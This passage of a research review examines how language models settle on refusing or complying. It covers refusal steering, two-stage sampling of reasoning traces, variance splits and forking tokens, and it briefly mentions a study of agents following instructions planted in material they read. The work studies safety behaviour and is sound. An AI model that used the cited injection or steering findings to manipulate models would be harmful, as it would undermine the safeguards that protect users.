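Even Gemma's smoother curve doesn't show that the boundary is gradual for individual prompts, because each rate is an average over 100 prompts. If each prompt switches abruptly but at a different strength, the curve shows the share of prompts that have switched by each strength.

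Another experiment shows this effect in real data. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) added refusal signals to several models in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model works through a task with tools. Pinto used greedy decoding, so each prompt had one fixed outcome at each signal strength, apart from small numerical effects. The results across about 200 prompts still formed smooth curves with measurable midpoints. Nearly all of that smoothness must have come from different prompts switching at different strengths. The experiment doesn't show whether prompts would also switch abruptly at higher temperatures.

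The midpoints also depended on the setting. From chat to the agent setting, the midpoint rose from 4.8 to 5.9 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 2,320 to 1,434 for Gemma 3 12B. The raw units aren't comparable across models, but the ratios are, and both Qwen and Gemma needed about 62% as much strength in the agent setting as in chat.

Very strong signals can also damage the responses. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo 2 7B, the refusal effect was near its maximum at strength 30 but vanished by 43 because the output became incoherent. The fitted curve put the midpoint at 37, in the middle of this collapse, and Pinto excluded the result. Pinto also required at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest, and a fitted midpoint within the tested range. Researchers could apply the same rule to individual prompts, collect 20 or more responses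 at each strength at an ordinary sampling temperature, and label incoherent responses separately from refusals.

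## Whether a 50% rate hides decided paths

When a model complies with a prompt half the time, the outcome may remain open until the answer begins, or each reasoning trace may already determine it, with half the traces leading to compliance and half to refusal. Collecting more final answers would give a more precise estimate of the compliance rate, but it wouldn't distinguish these two cases. Each response comes from a new trace followed by an answer, so in both cases the responses are independent and have the same probability of complying.

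Sampling in two stages can test whether the trace determines the outcome. The researcher first collects several traces for one prompt, then gives each completed trace back to the model and collects several answers that continue from it. Two answers from the same trace always agree if the trace determines the outcome, but agree only half the time if the model is still undecided when the trace ends. With ten traces and two answers from each, an undecided model would produce ten matching pairs only once in 1,024 experiments, so twenty paired answers can separate these extremes, which no number of independent answers could do.

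The method needs a model that writes a reasoning trace and lets researchers supply one. In a model without a trace, nothing random happens before the answer begins, apart from numerical differences and any routing between models, so a mid-range refusal rate can't be a hidden mixture of reasoning paths. Most of the small models Larsen tested write no trace.

### Splitting the variance

Let q be the compliance rate of answers that follow one particular trace. It varies from trace to trace, with an average of p. The variance of a single response then splits into two parts:

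p(1 − p) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

The first part equals p − E[q²] and the second, Var(q), equals E[q²] − p², so they add up to p − p², or p(1 − p). The first measures how much answers from the same trace differ, and the second measures how much q varies between traces. Dividing Var(q) by p(1 − p) gives the share of the variation that the trace accounts for. In every row of this table, p is 50%.

| Compliance rate given the trace | E[q(1 − q)] | Var(q) | Share due to the trace |
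|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 30% or 70%, equally often | 0.21 | 0.04 | 16% |
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 0.17 | 0.08 | 33% |
| 10% or 90%, equally often | 0.09 | 0.16 | 64% |
| 0% or 100%, equally often | 0 | 0.25 | 100% |

The first row describes an undecided model, and the last describes a pure hidden mixture. In the fourth row, over a third of the variance still comes from sampling the answer after the trace, even though each trace leads to the same outcome nine times in ten.

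Too few answers per trace make traces look more different than they are. With r answers per trace, the observed rates have variance Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/r, where q is a trace's true rate. If q is always 50%, differences between traces account for none of the variance in outcomes, but they appear to account for 20% with five answers per trace and 50% with two. With one answer, they appear to account for 100%, because every trace seems to lead to a single outcome. The subtraction that recovers the variance of true rates across prompts also corrects this error when applied to the traces of one prompt. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar correction when measuring how early AI agents settle on an action.

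Researchers also need to make the split separately for each prompt. If they pool prompts first, a difference between an easy request and a harmful one will look like a difference between traces.

### Five traces and five answers

Yamaguchi and colleagues applied the two-stage design to refusals. They started with 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks and added 500 borderline ones for this analysis, because some models refused too many of the original prompts. Each of four open reasoning models wrote five traces per prompt and five answers per trace, at a temperature of 0.6. A judge that did not see the traces scored each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (specific and convincing help).

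They compared the standard deviation of all the scores for a prompt with the standard deviation of the scores from one trace, averaging both over prompts.

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers from one trace | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

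These reductions are not shares of variance, and part of each arises because the first column uses up to 25 scores per prompt and the second uses only five. Small samples tend to understate a standard deviation, especially when one outcome is rare. If a prompt had a compliance rate of 10% whatever the trace, the average standard deviation would still fall by about a third. Qwen3-8B's 38% reduction could therefore be largely an artefact if most of its variation came from prompts with rare exceptions. GPT-OSS-20B's 93% could not, because sample size alone never produces a reduction above about 60%. For that model, fewer than one trace in a hundred can have led to both a flat refusal and a full answer.

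However, some of the variation that remains within a trace has nothing to do with refusing, because a model that always complies still gets different scores when its answers vary in detail.

Individual prompts give clearer evidence than these averages. For at least 32 prompts on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and at least 32 on GPT-OSS-20B, the scores varied widely overall but hardly at all within any one trace. If every trace had left the outcome at 50%, five traces would each produce five matching answers about once in a million prompts. For example, GPT-OSS-20B wrote five traces for a request for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned, and ten answers from each had average scores of 1.00, 0.95, 0, 0 and 0. Hidden mixtures therefore do exist, since this prompt's compliance rate of about 40% combined two traces that almost always led to compliance with three that led to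 refusal.

This establishes that the outcome was settled before the answer began. It may have been settled late, because a completed trace often states the verdict. GPT-OSS-20B was trained to reason about safety policies in its trace, and once the trace says that it must refuse, the answer is nearly determined. A trace could go back and forth for hundreds of words, reach a verdict only in the last line and still show a share of 100%.

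### Where in the trace the outcome settles

To find where the model commits to complying or refusing, researchers cut a trace short, let the model finish it many times from there, and calculate q for the partial trace. On average, the share of variance that the partial trace explains can only rise as the cut moves later, because a longer partial trace contains everything in a shorter one. Only the speed of the rise is therefore informative.

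Yamaguchi and colleagues cut each model's output after every sentence and generated ten completions from each cut, using 32 prompts per model. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the variation among completions dropped sharply near the start, often after the first sentence. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell more gradually.

The experiment used only prompts that met two conditions. The standard deviation over all of a prompt's answers had to be at least 0.43, which for yes-or-no outcomes means a compliance rate between about 25% and 75%. The standard deviation among answers from the same trace had to average at most 0.03, which excluded every prompt on which the model was still undecided when it began to answer. The experiment can therefore show where hidden mixtures form, but not what fraction of mid-range prompts are hidden mixtures.

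The first sentence of a trace often settles the outcome for the DeepSeek model, though not always. Yamaguchi and colleagues took 28 opening sentences from its traces on six prompts and sampled 15 completions from each. Thirteen openings had an average score of 0.2 or less and nine had 0.8 or more, even though openings for the same prompt often meant nearly the same thing. The other six scored in between. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Both models were trained to imitate traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1 and may have acquired the same tendencies from it.

 

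The gradual decline in GPT-OSS-20B is weaker evidence because, as with response curves, an average over 32 prompts would look gradual even if each trace settled abruptly at a different sentence. The individual traces the researchers plotted also seemed to change gradually, but with only ten completions at each cut, the standard error is as high as 16 percentage points.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) reach a stronger conclusion about four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B: later reasoning mostly continues a course set early on. They sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and collected eight answers from each cut. They then averaged 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of answers with a given outcome. This measure is 1 when the outcome is evenly split and 0 when it is certain, and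 its average was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut.

They compare the average with that of a fair coin, which would score 0.875 with eight answers. But most prompts have rates far from 50% even before a trace is fixed. If a model always gave the same outcome on 85% of prompts and refused half the time on the rest, regardless of what it wrote in its traces, the average would be only 0.13. We should therefore expect a low average whenever few prompts have mid-range rates. The right baseline is 4p(1 − p) for the same prompts with no trace fixed, and the prompts that matter are those where that baseline is high.

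Ri and colleagues' work on wavering is more informative. They used three other models to label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched between refusal and compliance at least once. They then collected 100 answers from before and after each switch, and found that about three-quarters of switches happened when the refusal rate was already at most 5% or at least 95%. A trace that contains arguments for both refusing and complying is therefore poor evidence that the outcome is undecided.

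Ri and colleagues also predicted refusals from the model's internal activity at the first token of the trace. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that ended in compliance, their predictor ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report a similar result for decisions to use a tool, which they could sometimes predict before the model had written any reasoning. Ri and colleagues used one response per prompt, so their predictor mostly had to tell different prompts apart, and it could do that by detecting which ones the model usually refuses. Their result therefore doesn't prove that models decide first and reason afterwards. A score based on the prompt alone is the same for every response to that prompt, and Jia and colleagues prove that such a score does exactly as well as chance at picking out which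 of those responses will comply.

Studies of behaviour other than refusal suggest that models can commit to an outcome slowly. Jia and colleagues studied whether agents follow instructions that a third party has planted in material they read. Among cases where Qwen3-8B's outcome varied, the first 30% of the reasoning accounted for 36% of the variance, the first half for 55% and the first 70% for 62%. For Qwen3-14B the figures were 30%, 32% and 66%, so a large part of its commitment came late. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tracked which action a model would choose if forced to stop reasoning. The preferred action changed six times on average before it stabilised, typically about halfway through the reasoning, and the paper describes this change as gradual rather than sharp.

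### Forks and false forks

An average over many responses can change gradually even if each response turns abruptly at a few points. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) proposed that single "forking tokens" can send a response towards a different outcome. They resampled GPT-3.5's answers from successive tokens and found many such tokens, some as trivial as punctuation marks.

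Some of the apparent instability in such experiments is sampling noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with two 8-billion-parameter models. With 20 completions per position, real forks were hard to distinguish from chance. With hundreds, the curves were smooth except at a few points where the distribution of answers changed suddenly. The differences between repeated estimates shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of completions, as expected from independent sampling. Ten completions per sentence are therefore probably too few to locate a fork in a single refusal trace, unless the fork is very large.

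Token probabilities can help locate forks with less computation than resampling, but they can mislead. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) found that continuations diverged more when resampling started where token uncertainty had jumped. In a maths example from *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), however, six of the ten places picked for high uncertainty came after the outcome was settled, where the alternatives were only interchangeable wordings. Similarly, uncertainty between "can't" and "cannot" doesn't show that a model might still comply. Researchers have to resample and label the outcomes to find out whether it might.

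Researchers should also resample from text that the model wrote itself. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that inserting outside text into a trace had small and unstable effects on decisions compared with selecting from the model's own continuations. An edited trace may be one the model would almost never produce, and its q would then be weak evidence about where the original 50% came from.

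### Does a 50% rate mean the model is unsure?

Even if we know when a model commits to complying or refusing, we still don't know whether a mid-range rate expresses uncertainty. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow and colleagues explicitly treat the frequency of an answer as the model's degree of belief. One reasonable argument for this is that pretraining rewards a model for matching its token probabilities to human text. If half the people who receive a certain kind of request help and half decline, the best prediction is 50% for each, and a model that has learned this has learned something true about the request.

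The argument is weaker for choices than for predictions. Someone who is 60% confident that a request is harmless has no reason to refuse it 40% of the time. If helping is the better choice at that level of confidence, it is the better choice every time. A compliance rate also changes with the sampling temperature, even though the model has the same information about the request.

Models also seem unable to control how often they give each answer. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 stated probability distributions, including a simple one with a 70% chance of one outcome. Ten of the models failed on every distribution when each of 1,000 draws came from a separate request. The median pass rate was 7% when a model produced all 1,000 draws in one response.

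The test is strict, since a model that gave the 70% outcome 74% of the time would fail. A model could also be poor at following instructions to randomise while its ordinary responses still reflected real doubt. The result is mainly evidence against the idea that a model complies with half of its users as a deliberate compromise.

The digit lists that Gu and colleagues collected look more like a hidden mixture. Models that put nearly all their probability on one digit at each step still got the overall proportions about right. On the flatter of two target distributions, each digit's share of their lists was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for models that spread their probabilities more widely. A balanced total can come from a series of near-certain choices, so the total alone is not evidence that any one choice was uncertain.

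### Can models locate their own boundary?

If a mid-range rate reflected uncertainty that a model could detect, we might expect it to be able to identify roughly where its behaviour changes. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, using yes-or-no predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Seven models each made a prediction and then tried to change the case just enough to reverse it. Because every case came from a small grid of possible values, the researchers could find the true smallest change.

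On average, the models found the smallest change that would reverse the prediction only 14.9% of the time. On the income task, when they had no instruction to keep the change small, 97% of their changes reversed the prediction, but the changes were larger than needed. When they had to make the change minimal, it was usually too small, and only 36% of changes reversed the prediction.

Mayne and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B repeat the income predictions with 50 wordings of the prompt at a temperature of 1.0. Its predictions varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the failed changes failed under all 50 wordings. The boundary was fairly sharp for this simple task, so instability does not explain why the model failed to locate it.

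There is less evidence on refusals. While preparing test questions, Jordan asked Claude Opus 5 to introspect and write requests it would find hard. Only 22.5% were usable, meaning the model refused at least once in four tries and the judges agreed on enough of the responses. When GPT-5.6 sol wrote questions after seeing examples that Opus 5 had refused and answered, 70.0% were usable. Jordan concludes that models predict their own refusals poorly.

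That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. A third method also used examples but required each question to use a different combination of subject and allegation, and only 22.8% of its questions were usable. The 70.0% may be due as much to staying close to known refusals as to any advantage over introspection. One refusal in four tries is also a loose standard, because a request that Opus 5 always refuses would meet it as easily as one it refuses half the time.

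A model that predicts its own refusals poorly may still be uncertain, since its internal activity could represent uncertainty that it cannot report. But because its predictions are poor, asking it whether a request is borderline cannot replace sampling its responses.

### Comparing models with people

An external test would compare the variation in a model's responses with people's disagreement over the same requests. The image-classification correlations mentioned earlier give little guidance for refusals. Human disagreement would need to be measured as carefully as the model's variation. If ten people split five to five on whether a model should comply, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of the wider population in favor of complying runs from 24% to 76%.

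Even a strong correlation would leave open whether the model's split resembles a real disagreement, which two-stage sampling can help determine. Suppose people divide evenly over the surrogacy post, and GPT-OSS-20B complies about 40% of the time. If its complying traces contain the considerations that persuade people to help, such as the value of political argument, and its refusing traces contain those that persuade people to decline, the mixture resembles a real disagreement. If both sets of traces include the same considerations and differ only in how they happen to begin, the similar percentages are a coincidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B looks more like the second case on the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, where a small change in the wording of the first sentence often reversed the outcome.
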